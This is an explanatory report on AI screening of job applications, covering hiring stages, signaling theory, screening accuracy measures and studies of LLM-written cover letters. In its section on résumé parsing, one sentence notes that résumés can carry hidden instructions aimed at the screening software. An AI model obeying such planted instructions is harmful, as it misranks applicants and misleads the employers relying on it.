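# Screening job applications with AI: how it works and whether it improves hiring

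## Hiring stages, signals and measures of a good hire

An employer picks a stranger based on documents, tests and conversation, and learns only months later whether the choice was good. Employers have used software to help sort applications for decades. In the past few years, both employers and applicants have also started using large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can write, summarise, score and converse. Applicants use them to write résumés and cover letters and to prepare for interviews. Employers use them, along with older kinds of AI, to sort applications, hold interviews and mark tests.

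Whether AI screening improves hiring depends on how improvement is measured. An employer can count hours saved or interviews passed within weeks. Match quality, meaning how well the new employee and the job suit each other in performance, retention and satisfaction, takes a year or more to observe. Claims that AI finds better candidates are often based on interview results rather than match quality.

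### One vacancy, from advertisement to first year

Suppose a manufacturer needs an accounts assistant. The hiring manager describes the work, and a recruiter turns the description into an advertisement, usually by editing the last one. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 Harvard Business School and Accenture report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues, found that 72% of employers reused an old posting for middle-skill jobs with slight changes or none. Requirements accumulate as a result, and screening software later takes its criteria from them. Employers and applicants can both use AI even at this early stage. *AI in action*, a guide from the recruitment firm Robert Walters, describes AI assistants that draft job advertisements, applicants who generate their CVs with AI, and bots that apply to jobs in bulk.

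Applications then arrive in an applicant tracking system, the database and workflow software the employer uses to handle them. Many employers add what Fuller and colleagues call a recruiting management system, which can score applicants and schedule interviews. Using software to read, score, rank or reject incoming applications is called automated inbound processing. Older systems first remove everyone who lacks a stated credential or has some unwanted attribute, then rank the rest by criteria such as years of experience or keywords. Almost half the employers in the Harvard survey filtered out middle-skill applicants with an employment gap of more than six months. This filter would reject someone who had left work for that long to nurse a sick husband, and no recruiter would open the file. An LLM can replace such rules by comparing the whole résumé with the advertisement.

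Some employers put a test between the application and the shortlist (the applicants whom a recruiter or a system passes on to the next stage). *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied one such pipeline, run by the vendor pymetrics for 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games. A model then compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees in the role and gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The system recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, on average 58.2% of those who applied for a position. Because a typical position received about 2,400 applications, the paper treats applicants who were not recommended as rejected.

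If our accounts assistant is shortlisted, the next stage is an interview. This may be with a person, with an AI system that asks questions and follows up on the answers, or through a web page that records answers to set questions. Applicants have their own AI tools, and Robert Walters mentions deepfakes and real-time help with answers. After the interviews, the employer makes an offer. The applicant can refuse it, and some who accept never turn up. AI plays a smaller role at this stage, though either side can ask an LLM to draft or weigh the terms. During the first year, the employer finally sees the person work.

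In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 representative works, Zhao and Wei (2026) argue that a single "match score" conflates separate questions: whether a person meets the requirements, whether either side wants the other, and whether the employer should move the person to the next stage. A system trained on clicks or applications may have learned mostly who saw which advertisement.

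### How many employers screen with AI

Nearly everyone repeats the figure of 90% for the share of employers that use hiring algorithms. Bommasani and colleagues write that over 90% of US employers rely on them to screen or rank applicants. The World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025), an opinion article about an AI interviewer from the firm micro1, gives the figure as more than 90% of employers, without limiting it to the US. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives "roughly 90%", qualifies it with "allegedly", and cites the World Economic Forum article and a New York Times story.

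The most likely origin is *Hidden Workers*, whose wording and percentages fit. It surveyed 2,275 executives in January and February 2020, about a third each in the United States, Britain and Germany, all at firms with at least 50 employees. It reported that more than 90% of employers used their recruiting management system to filter or rank applicants at the start (94% for middle-skill jobs and 92% for high-skill ones). But only 63% of the employers had such a system (75% in the United States), so the 94% only makes sense as a share of those with one. If so, about 59% of the firms surveyed used software to filter or rank middle-skill applicants, and about 70% of the American firms did if the same rate held there.

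The survey also did not count AI in the present sense. Fuller and colleagues describe the systems as powered by AI and machine learning, but they asked whether the system ranked or filtered people, so a simple rule that rejects everyone without a degree would qualify. The answers predate ChatGPT by more than two years.

The World Economic Forum article's claim that about 88% of companies use some form of AI for initial screening is similarly doubtful. *Hidden Workers* gives 88% as the share of employers who believed that their process screened out qualified high-skill candidates for not matching the exact criteria. The article mentions that problem three sentences later, so its 88% may originally have referred to those employers rather than to companies using AI.

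More recent evidence is limited. *Staggering Piles of Applicants—and Rejections*, by the recruitment consultancy Korn Ferry, cites figures from the Society for Human Resource Management showing that AI use in human resources rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Korn Ferry calls the technology "dominant", but 43% is less than half, and the figure covers all HR work, not just screening. Large employers probably use AI more. Bommasani and colleagues report that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from the vendor HireVue in May 2023. Since large firms attract very many applicants, the share of applications screened by an algorithm could well exceed the share of employers that use one.

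### Why a cover letter used to carry information

An employer who reads a cover letter learns from both the text and the fact that the applicant bothered to write it. The economist Michael Spence explained how such effort can inform employers in "Job Market Signaling" (1973), using education as his example. Suppose employers can see degrees but not ability, and abler people find a degree easier to finish. Then a degree can raise wages even if it teaches nothing useful, because less able people will not find it worth the trouble. An action of this kind is called a costly signal, and it informs employers because it is less of a burden for able or interested applicants than for others.

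The cost difference does all the work. Let a tailored letter take a keen and capable applicant one hour, since she already knows the company and writes easily. Let it take an indifferent applicant four hours. If the better chance of an interview is worth two hours of anybody's time, she writes the letter and he doesn't, and the employer can tell them apart before reading a word. In general the signal separates the two when

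cost to the keen applicant < benefit of sending it < cost to the other.

Keenness can also work through the middle term, because an interview is worth more to someone who would actually take the job.

If both applicants use an LLM, the letter takes her five minutes and him ten. That is little enough time for the letter to be worth sending, so both send one, and the employer learns nothing from receiving it. This happens even if every letter is better written than before, and researchers have since measured a loss of this kind. Facts in the letter that the employer can check, such as a professional licence, are still useful, but the effort of writing one no longer helps the employer tell the right applicant from the wrong one. Asking for a longer letter doesn't help, because an LLM can write two pages about as easily as one. A replacement has to be something that still takes more effort for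 the wrong applicant than for the right one.

### What a screener gains and loses

When effort no longer sorts applicants, the screener, human or automated, has to do more of the sorting. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 applicants would do well in the job, and a fairly good screener passes 60 of them, along with 140 of the other 900.

| | Would do well | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
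| Passed | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Rejected | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The share of good applicants rises from 10% in the pool to 30% on the shortlist, so an interviewer now has to see between three and four people, on average, to meet a good one, instead of ten. But screening also rejects 40 good applicants, who lose their chance of being hired however many vacancies there are. Their loss may not matter to an employer with one vacancy, since 60 good applicants remain, but an employer with 80 vacancies cannot fill them all with good people from this shortlist.

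The percentage of correct decisions is a misleading measure here. The screener gets 820 of 1,000 cases right, or 82%, but a screener that rejected everybody would get 900 right, or 90%.

A better summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen good applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen weak one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When the only scores are pass and fail, a tie counts as half. The probability that the good applicant passes and the weak one fails is 0.6 × 0.844, or about 0.507. The probability that both get the same result is 0.431, and half of that is 0.216. The AUC is the sum of 0.507 and 0.216, about 0.72.

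The share of good applicants on a shortlist depends on how rare they are in the pool, but the AUC does not, because it compares one success with one failure. If only 20 of the 1,000 applicants would do well, the same screener passes 12 of them and about 152 others, so good applicants make up 7% of the shortlist. An employer therefore cannot judge from a vendor's AUC how good the shortlist will be without knowing roughly what share of the pool would do well.

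### Which outcomes come close to match quality

The example assumed that somebody knows which applicants would do well. Real studies have to use an observable outcome instead, and the possible outcomes vary widely in how closely they track match quality.

Agreement with recruiters is the least direct measure of a good hire. Researchers check whether the system picks the people whom recruiters rated highly or whom the firm hired before. Castleman and colleagues object that recruiters also make poor decisions and have biases, so a system that agreed with them perfectly would repeat their mistakes. Similarity to current staff, which pymetrics used to train its models, has much the same weakness, because earlier recruiters chose those staff. To avoid relying on recruiters' judgments, Castleman and colleagues construct pairs of résumés in which one candidate has all the relevant qualifications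 of the other and some more, so the right choice is known in advance. They call success on these pairs necessary but not sufficient, since real applicants seldom differ so clearly.

The next measure is the interview pass rate. In an experiment described in the World Economic Forum article, researchers randomly assigned applicants to either a résumé ranking or an AI interview, and recruiters sent the best of each group to human interviewers. The human interviewers passed 53.12% of those from the AI interview and 28.57% of those from the résumé ranking. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of the two routes, but only of how well the applicants interview. If AI and human interviewers both reward fluent talk, the pass rate will rise even if the people hired are no better at the work.

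An offer means the employer has decided to hire the candidate, often after several people have seen them, but the decision still rests on opinions formed before the candidate has done the job. A start means the applicant has accepted, so it is the first outcome both sides have agreed to. Retention is the first outcome that reflects experience of the job, but it is ambiguous because a very good employee may leave for a better job while a mediocre one stays for lack of alternatives.

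Job performance is the closest measure of a good hire, but studies capture it imprecisely. Most use a supervisor's rating. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, cite average reliabilities of 0.61 for ratings in non-managerial jobs and 0.46 in managerial ones, where 1 would mean ratings free of random error. They add that many studies don't specify whether the rating covered only the job's tasks or also teamwork and conduct.

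This order ranks outcomes, not the quality of studies. A randomised experiment on pass rates can provide much better evidence about pass rates than a loose before-and-after comparison provides about performance, but it is still not evidence about performance. Zhao and Wei likewise note that improvements on a platform's historical data do not prove better hiring or better work.

### The applicants whose work nobody sees

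Another drawback of performance as a measure is that employers observe it only for the people they hire, which a better rating form cannot fix. In the example, the firm has no performance data on the 40 good applicants whom the screener rejected, so a model retrained on the firm's records will have no performance data on them either. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Even with 4 million applications, Bommasani and colleagues could not determine whether applicants whom the algorithms rejected everywhere would have done well in those jobs.

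The gap also distorts what the firm concludes about the people it did hire. In an invented example, 400 applicants fall into four equal groups, according to whether they did well or badly on a test and in an interview. Of those who did well on both, 80% would succeed in the job, compared with 50% of those who did well on only one and 20% of those who did well on neither. Across all applicants, 65% of high test scorers and 35% of low scorers would succeed, a difference of 30 points. If the firm hires everyone with at least one good result, the high scorers it hires still succeed 65% of the time, but the low scorers succeed 50% of the time because they all did well in the interview. The difference among hires is only 15 points, so a manager who looked only at the staff would underrate the test by half.

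A comparison between a new screener and human recruiters is lopsided if it includes only people whom one of them selected. Suppose a firm tests the screener on its past hires, all of whom recruiters approved. The test can show which bad hires the screener would have rejected, but not which good applicants it would have accepted and the recruiters turned away, because those applicants have no performance record. Likewise, a test of recruiters on a screener's past picks would miss the good applicants whom the recruiters would have accepted but the screener rejected.

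An employer can reduce the problem by hiring a few applicants from below the cut-off, though this is expensive and risky. It can also randomly assign applicants to two hiring processes and compare the people hired through each. This shows which process yields better employees, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed.

### Predictive validity and what the older methods achieve

Personnel psychologists have dealt with this problem for a century, mostly by statistical correction. Their standard measure is predictive validity, the correlation between a selection score and a later outcome such as job performance, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a useless score. The pass-or-fail screener above has a correlation of 0.33 with success. For graded scores, if scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a validity of 0.42 means that the higher scorer of two random applicants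 is the better worker about 64% of the time. At 0.19, the figure is 56%.

Researchers usually correct the raw correlation twice. They first divide it by the square root of the rating's reliability, to remove noise in the supervisors' judgements. The second correction is for range restriction, the narrowing of scores among the hired that shrank the gap in the 400-applicant example. If r is the correlation among employees and u is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees, the estimate for applicants is

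r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1)).

With r = 0.25 and u = 1.5 this gives 0.36.

The formula is correct, but for decades researchers used the wrong values of u. Sackett and colleagues explain that these values came from studies that tested applicants and followed them up, where the narrowing can be large. About 80% of studies instead tested people already in the job, whom the firm had almost never hired using that test. In those studies the narrowing is usually small and u is close to 1, so a raw 0.25 should have stayed near 0.25. Removing the overcorrection lowered many estimates and changed their order. The table compares the standard 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter with the 2022 revision. Its last column gives the tenth percentile of the revised estimates, which a method should exceed in nine out of ten settings.

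| Method | 1998 | 2022 | Later update | Tenth percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | | 0.23 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | | −0.01 |
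| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | | −0.07 |

Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a set scheme, now predict job performance best on average, but the results vary widely. Sackett and colleagues suggest reading the average correlation as 0.42 plus or minus 0.24, a range that should cover four in five settings. A cautious employer might prefer the biographical questionnaire, which has a slightly lower average but a higher bottom of the range. Years of experience is a weak predictor, yet many résumé filters rank applicants by it.

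Both updates came within about a year. For cognitive ability, a meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century found a raw correlation with job performance of 0.16, or 0.23 after correction. This may be lower than in older studies because modern jobs involve less manufacturing and more teamwork. The estimate for assessment centres, where trained observers watch candidates do simulated tasks, rose because they are mostly used for managerial jobs, whose performance ratings are less reliable. Replacing a reliability of 0.60 with 0.46 in the first correction raises the estimate from 0.29 to 0.33.

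Researchers disagree about the demotion of cognitive tests. Berry, Lievens and colleagues, in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, conclude that an employer who combines several methods can generally drop the cognitive test with little or no loss of validity. Dropping it also substantially reduces adverse impact, which is a substantially lower selection rate for one group (in US practice, below four-fifths of the highest group's rate). Oh, Le and Roth argued that range restriction can matter in studies of current employees as well. Sackett and colleagues accept this, but calculate that it matters only if the test correlates above 0.70 with the original basis for hiring and the firm hired at most one applicant in ten, which they find implausible as an average. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), including Oh, still defend the tests for both hiring and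 admissions in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*. The case for the lower validity figures looks stronger, at least for overall performance in ordinary jobs. Sackett and colleagues still support cognitive tests for jobs that begin with long and costly training.

None of these figures is for an AI tool. When readers of the 2022 revision asked how games, recorded video interviews and automatic essay scoring compare, Sackett and colleagues could only reply that they hoped the evidence would soon accumulate. The 0.42 for structured interviews comes from research on conventional interviews, and the results vary widely. Even if an AI interviewer has fixed questions and a scoring scheme, much like a structured interview, that similarity is a weak guide to how well the particular system will work.

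## Applications written with AI

Under Spence's theory of costly signals, written applications should become less informative now that an LLM can write them. Researchers have found such a loss in an experiment and on a large online marketplace, but in other cases they found that writing help did employers no visible harm, or even made good applicants easier to spot. The outcome depends mostly on which applicants gain most from the help.

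### What applicants use AI for

Many applicants give an LLM a few facts about their career and get back a draft letter or résumé in fluent professional prose. Others paste in the job advertisement and have the LLM emphasize the experience that matches and add a sentence about the firm. Applicants who are not comfortable writing in the language of the job can write in their own and have the LLM translate. Software can also collect advertisements, generate a letter for each and submit it, so people can apply for jobs they have never read about.

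Applicants seldom tell employers or researchers when they have used AI, so some of the best usage data come from a tool built into a marketplace. On Freelancer.com, employers post short digital tasks, and freelancers bid for them with a price and a brief letter. In April 2023 the site introduced the AI Bid Writer, which writes a letter from the job description and the freelancer's profile in one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, report that 65% of freelancers with access tried it within about five months. Use varied widely, with 47% using it for less than a tenth of their applications and 26% for more than nine-tenths. Freelancers sent over three-quarters of the AI letters within a minute of clicking the button, leaving little time for editing.

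The tool wrote about 17% of all the letters in that period. Total AI use was probably higher, since freelancers could also use ChatGPT. None of these figures describes job seekers in general.

Some freelancers also appear to automate their applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on the same site and found that 18% of applications had no recorded visit to the job page. They think these freelancers probably used a script to fetch the advertisements. The share of applications without a plausible reading time was higher before ChatGPT (40%) than after (24%), so such scripts are older than LLMs.

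### How AI help changes what an employer can learn

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, represent the apparent quality of an application by a number s:

s = a + e_n + G·e_g + noise.

Here, a is the applicant's effort, e_n is expertise, which makes a good application easier to write, and e_g is the boost this particular applicant gets from AI. G is 1 when applicants have AI and 0 when they don't. The employer sees s and knows G but cannot see the other terms. It cares only about expertise, so it makes its best estimate of e_n from s and rewards the applicant in proportion to that estimate.

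Effort doesn't affect how applicants compare in this model, because they all choose the same amount. A higher s raises the reward per point equally for every applicant, and the burden of effort a is the same for everyone (a²/2), so every application improves equally. Experts stand out because expertise adds directly to quality, rather than because effort is easier for them, as in Spence's model.

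How much the employer learns depends on ρ, the correlation between expertise and s. If σ² is the variance of expertise among applicants, the average squared error of the employer's estimates is

average loss = (1 − ρ²)σ².

The loss ranges from σ² when ρ is 0, which means the application is useless, to zero when ρ is 1. If AI lowers ρ from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss rises from 0.75σ² to 0.84σ², an increase of 12%. This is smaller than the 20% fall in the correlation because the application removed only a quarter of the uncertainty even without AI.

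ρ can fall from 0.5 to 0.4 even if AI doesn't favour weak applicants. Suppose expertise has a variance of 1 and noise a variance of 3, so that ρ is 1/√4, or 0.5. If AI then adds a boost with a variance of 2.25 that is unrelated to expertise, perhaps because some people are better at prompting, the variance of s rises to 6.25 and ρ falls to 1/√6.25, or 0.4. An employer can't tell how much of an excellent application comes from expertise and how much from a large AI boost.

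If the boost varies with expertise and the variances stay the same, ρ = (1 + c)/√(6.25 + 2c), where c is the covariance between boost and expertise (1.5 times their correlation).

| Correlation of AI boost with expertise | ρ | Average loss | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.50 | 0.75 | |
| −0.5 | 0.11 | 0.99 | +32% |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.84 | +12% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.60 | −19% |

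If AI improves non-experts' applications more than experts', the non-experts catch up and the employer can barely tell the two groups apart. AI makes screening more accurate when it helps experts much more, because the gap widens. A slight advantage for experts is not enough, because it has to outweigh the extra variation that AI introduces. In theory, AI could also improve screening by helping non-experts so much that experts stood out by their worse applications, but Cowgill and colleagues doubt that this happens much.

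In the example with an unrelated boost, the employer learns less even though applications become more varied. People often worry about the opposite, that AI will make all applications look alike.

### Evaluators reading pitches written with ChatGPT

To measure the effect, the three economists ran experiments in spring and summer 2023 with participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. In the hiring experiment, each applicant had worked in either data science or management consulting and wrote pitches for jobs in both fields. Applicants first wrote each pitch unaided and could then use ChatGPT to rewrite it. People with hiring experience in the field each read eight pitches. The researchers told them which ones involved ChatGPT and asked how likely each writer was to have worked in the field. In a parallel experiment, entrepreneurs pitched business ideas in retail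 and education to people with investing experience. Across both experiments, 801 evaluators made about 6,440 judgements of pitches from 343 writers.

ChatGPT raised the reading level of the pitches from that of a final-year high school student to that of a final-year university student. Evaluators rated the quality only slightly higher, at 2.91 out of 5 compared with 2.83. Half the writers were experts, and evaluators put the average chance of expertise at 45% with or without ChatGPT, so they did not become more gullible. But they found it harder to tell who the experts were, and *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* puts the increase in screening error at 4% to 9%. Evaluators were also willing to pay 6% to 9% more, or just over $2 on top of about $37, for costlier evidence such as a background check.

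The 4% to 9% comes from the uncertainty in the evaluators' answers and from the logarithm of their squared error. The plain average of squared error rose by only 0.003, from about 0.30, which could easily be chance. The measures differ because evaluators hedged more with ChatGPT. In the published counts, confidently right judgements fell from 22% to 19% of the total, and confidently wrong ones fell from 17% to 16%. The logarithm gives most weight to the loss of confidently right judgements.

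The evaluators were not good at the task even before ChatGPT made the pitches somewhat weaker evidence. Across all the pitches, the counts imply an AUC of about 0.54, barely better than chance. Answering 50% every time would have given a squared error of 0.25, lower than the evaluators' actual average.

The setting also differed from real hiring, where employers seldom know who used AI and usually have a résumé that lists previous jobs. The ChatGPT version was always a second draft, so revision alone may explain some of its polish. "Experts" were people who had worked in the field, regardless of their skill.

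The effect was reversed for writers from non-English-speaking countries. On the logarithmic measure, ChatGPT raised error by about 19% for writers from English-speaking countries and lowered it by about 16% for the others. The estimated covariance between boost and expertise was negative for writers from English-speaking countries (−0.034) and positive for the others (+0.056). Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone with limited English who has spent years in education still knows the English names of its software and methods and can use them to steer ChatGPT, while a non-expert with limited English knows fewer of these terms.

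This result is less certain than the overall one. The evaluators' uncertainty did not differ significantly between the two groups of writers. ChatGPT also improved pitches less for writers from non-English-speaking countries, although the model predicts a larger improvement where experts benefit most. The experiments used ChatGPT as it was in 2023. Newer LLMs need less guidance and work better from other languages, so non-experts may have caught up since then.

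### What a tailored letter was worth on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert looked for the same loss in a real freelance market, where applicants want the job and employers lose money on bad hires. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, posted between January 2021 and July 2024 with budgets of $30 to $250.

To measure tailoring, they had an LLM compare each letter with its job post and score it 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions cover whether the freelancer has clearly read the post, avoided boilerplate, understood the goal, understood the task's complexity and shown initiative. The other four cover relevant skills, evidence of experience, clear English and a professional tone. The tailoring questions count double, but a letter scores zero on them if it differs by less than 4% from another letter by the same freelancer. The total ranges from 0 to 18.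 On a small sample, the LLM disagreed with a human reader no more than two human readers disagreed with each other.

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employers valued these letters. With bid, reputation, country and time of arrival held constant, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved the chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. In applications from after March 2024, the same difference in score was worth only about $15.

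The letters had been informative because they reflected effort. Freelancers spent an average of a minute and a half reading the post and writing, but when the same person spent longer, the letter was usually better tailored. Those who had spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Most hiring studies lack such evidence about the work itself, though here it covers only the freelancers who were hired.

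After LLMs arrived, the time an applicant spent on a letter still predicted five-star work, but employers could no longer tell from the letter how long it had taken. Letters written with the site's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT, and the AI-tool letters that took longer scored lower. A high score no longer predicted that the job would be done well. Scores also varied more, with the standard deviation rising from 3.0 to 4.6. This resembles the worked example in which AI adds variation unrelated to expertise. In the ChatGPT experiments, by contrast, the pitches became more alike.

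A careful employer may still notice some of the effort behind an AI-assisted letter. Cui and colleagues compared AI-assisted letters by the same freelancer and found that those edited for about three minutes longer had a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, where the average chance was 0.44%. The editing may not have caused the difference, since freelancers probably spend more time on applications for jobs that suit them.

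### A simulated market without letters

The fall from $26 to $15 means that employers came to value tailored letters less, but not necessarily that they hired worse people. Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring with a simulation. They built a Spence-style model of the market before ChatGPT and inferred each freelancer's ability and cost of doing the job from the prices freelancers asked and the time they spent on applications. They then removed the letters from the model and calculated whom employers would hire based on price and visible characteristics such as reputation and country.

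In the simulated market, employers hire freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are estimates of what would happen if letters lost all their value and nothing else changed. Nobody has observed this shift in hiring on Freelancer.com.

The result depends mainly on two estimates. First, more able freelancers tend to have somewhat higher costs (the correlation is 0.19), perhaps because they have better alternatives, so they are at a disadvantage when freelancers can compete only on price. Second, the visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers can learn little from them. The letter scores had been far more useful, with a correlation of 0.55 with ability.

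In the simulation, good freelancers bear most of the harm. Average pay drops by 5%, and the number of hires per job drops by 1.5%. Employers gain slightly, by less than 1%, because lower prices more than make up for weaker work.

The 19% and 14% figures probably overstate what has happened so far. Employers still placed some value on tailored letters in 2024. In the simulation, they place none on them and cannot respond by setting a trial task or talking to more applicants. The estimates also depend on a measure of ability inferred from a model of how freelancers behave, since the researchers could not observe ability directly.

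### From cover letters to reputation

The November 2026 version of a paper by Cui and colleagues examined what employers did when the AI Bid Writer became available. The data cover 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring more simply, by how much vocabulary a letter shares with the job post, giving rare words extra weight.

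Only freelancers on the site's more expensive membership plans could use the tool, and employers could not see who had it. The researchers could therefore compare changes among 3,853 freelancers with access and 14,395 without. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and actually using the tool raised it by about 1.3. Freelancers whose earlier letters had been generic gained most. Access also seemed to increase the chance of a callback, meaning a private chat started by the employer, by about 5%, but that result no longer holds if the two groups would have followed even modestly different trends without the tool.

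Across the whole market, the link between a letter's tailoring and its chance of a callback weakened by 52% after the site launched its tool, and the link with job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 36% even among letters written without the tool. Some of those letters' writers may have used ChatGPT instead, but others presumably wrote their own and got less credit for tailoring them than before. The change was larger among employers who had hired on the site earlier (51%) than among those who had not (29%). ChatGPT was spreading at the same time, so the site's tool may not explain all of the difference between the periods before and after the launch.

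Employers instead relied more on reputation. The site gives each freelancer a score based on the number and quality of past reviews and uses it to rank applications. The link between this score and callbacks grew by 22%. By the paper's estimates, freelancers who scored half a point higher than others had been 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a callback, and were now 3.6 points more likely. The link between reputation and final offers did not change detectably, so the shift affected whom employers talked to more than whom they chose afterwards.

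Relying more on reputation hurts newcomers, who have no reviews. A carefully tailored letter was one of their few ways to stand out. Before the tool was introduced, a letter one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of being hired by 17%. Cui and colleagues warn that the change may favour established freelancers, but they do not report how many newcomers lost work because of it. The problem could be worse in ordinary hiring, where school-leavers have no public reviews and the obvious substitute is work experience. Years of experience barely predict performance, so employers who rely on them would shut out beginners and gain little.

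Even so, Cui and colleagues detected no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed task. Freelancers' bids and the winning prices also stayed level.

These steady totals are compatible with the simulation. A 1.5% drop in hiring would be hard to see in a few months of data, and the simulation's main prediction is about who gets the work, since a market can fill the same number of jobs with less able people. In Galdin and Silbert's own records, which run a year longer, hiring and completion rates after ChatGPT's release were 97% and 99% of their earlier levels. The average winning bid fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated 5% drop, but bids overall fell by about as much, and job posts also changed over those years.

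Researchers disagree over how well reputation can replace the cover letter. Cui and colleagues think employers may have kept matching at its old level partly by relying on work histories. But if visible characteristics explain only 3% of ability, as Galdin and Silbert estimate, reputation cannot replace much. The steady completion rate slightly favours Cui and colleagues, but it is weak evidence because a mediocre programmer can also finish most small jobs. A better test would compare the quality of the finished work before and after the change.

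### Clearer writing and false signals

An earlier experiment gives the strongest reason to doubt that writing help must harm employers. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a randomised trial on another large online labour market in June and July 2021. Half of the 480,948 new jobseekers in the trial got software that underlined errors in their profiles, which serve as résumés on the site, and suggested corrections to spelling, grammar and style. The software could not write paragraphs or respond to prompts.

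The main analysis covers the 194,700 people who completed a profile and got the site's approval. The software cut writing errors by about 5%. Within a month, 3.3% of those with the software had found work, compared with 3.1% of the control group, a relative increase of 8%. Among people who were hired, those with the software also earned 10% more per hour, although they had not asked for higher pay or sent more applications.

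Wiles and colleagues found no sign that the software led employers to hire weaker people and regret it, as it should have if good writing had been a signal of ability. Employers' private ratings averaged 8.56 out of 10 for workers with the software and 8.63 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Employers rehired both groups about equally often.

The ratings make it unlikely that the workers hired because of the software were much worse than the others, but they may have been moderately worse. They made up only about 8 in every 108 workers hired in the software group, so their ratings had little effect on the group average. If they had been 2.4 points worse (one standard deviation), the average would have fallen by about 0.18, and the trial would probably have detected it. If they had been 1.2 points worse, the average would have fallen by about 0.09, which is roughly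 the standard error, so the trial could easily have missed it.

Wiles and colleagues explain their result with what they call the clarity view. In their model, putting effort into a résumé lets productive workers show employers what they have done, but it doesn't help unproductive workers, who have nothing to show. How hard workers find it to write well is unrelated to how productive they are. Writing help therefore increases the number of productive workers who can make their case and does nothing for the others. In Cowgill and colleagues' terms, the whole boost goes to experts, and in that case AI makes screening more accurate.

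Suppose a woman applying for the accounts assistant's job has closed the monthly books at a hospital supplier for three years, but describes this so badly that the recruiter can't understand it. Correcting her sentences lets the recruiter see that she has this experience. Another applicant has never read the advertisement, and an LLM writes him a letter about how much the firm's new invoicing system interests him. The letter may describe his career accurately, but it gives the false impression that he has studied the job and wants it. In 2020, a recruiter could reasonably have drawn that conclusion from such a letter.

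An LLM can help applicants describe their qualifications clearly, and it can also make them seem more careful and interested than they are. It sometimes does both in the same letter, so banning or allowing AI does not separate the two uses. The effect on an employer depends on what it infers from the text. Clearer writing helps if the employer is looking for facts and the facts are true. But an employer looking for signs of care and interest can be misled, because an LLM can produce those signs for an applicant who has neither.

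The Freelancer.com evidence supports this distinction. Before LLMs, employers there valued tailoring, but Galdin and Silbert found that they placed no detectable value on the qualities covered by four general questions, which include clear English and professional tone. Software that corrects spelling may have done no harm in 2021 because it improved the English without changing the tailoring, which was the part of an application that showed effort.

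The trial also provides little evidence about a market in which every applicant has such help. Only some newcomers got the software, and they competed with everybody else, so part of the 8% may have come at other applicants' expense. That part would shrink as the tool spread. The trial couldn't settle what happens in writing jobs, where the writing in a résumé is a small sample of the work. In the version published in 2025, Wiles and colleagues recommend only "nongenerative" assistance to online platforms. In their 2023 paper, they had predicted that more capable tools would probably "ruin" writing as a signal of ability.

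## Automated screening of résumés

A résumé contains more facts that an employer can check than a cover letter does, so it should lose less of its value when applicants write with AI. But résumés still take time to read. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites research on software engineering jobs in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. At that pace, 2,400 applications would take more than 20 hours, which gives employers a reason to have software read them first.

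### From file to decision

Suppose 400 people apply for the accounts assistant's job. The software first parses each résumé, which means converting the file to plain text and sorting the text into fields such as employer, job title and dates. Page layouts can cause errors. For example, a parser that reads straight across a two-column page can attach a job title on the left to a skill on the right, and every later step then uses the jumbled text. The parser may also pass on text that a person would not notice, including hidden instructions to the screening software.

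The software also needs a list of requirements, which an LLM can extract from the advertisement. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used GPT-5.6 to sort 14 job descriptions into required and preferred qualifications. For our vacancy, the required list might be two years of bookkeeping, Excel and experience of closing monthly accounts, with payroll as a preference. A mistake in the list affects every applicant. If the software lists payroll as required, everyone without it loses marks, and an individual score won't show why.

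The software then scores each résumé against the list and ranks the applicants. Coarse scores leave many ties. If 30 applicants score 9 out of 10, 90 score 8, and the recruiter has time for 50, the software has to choose 20 of the 90 some other way, such as by who applied first.

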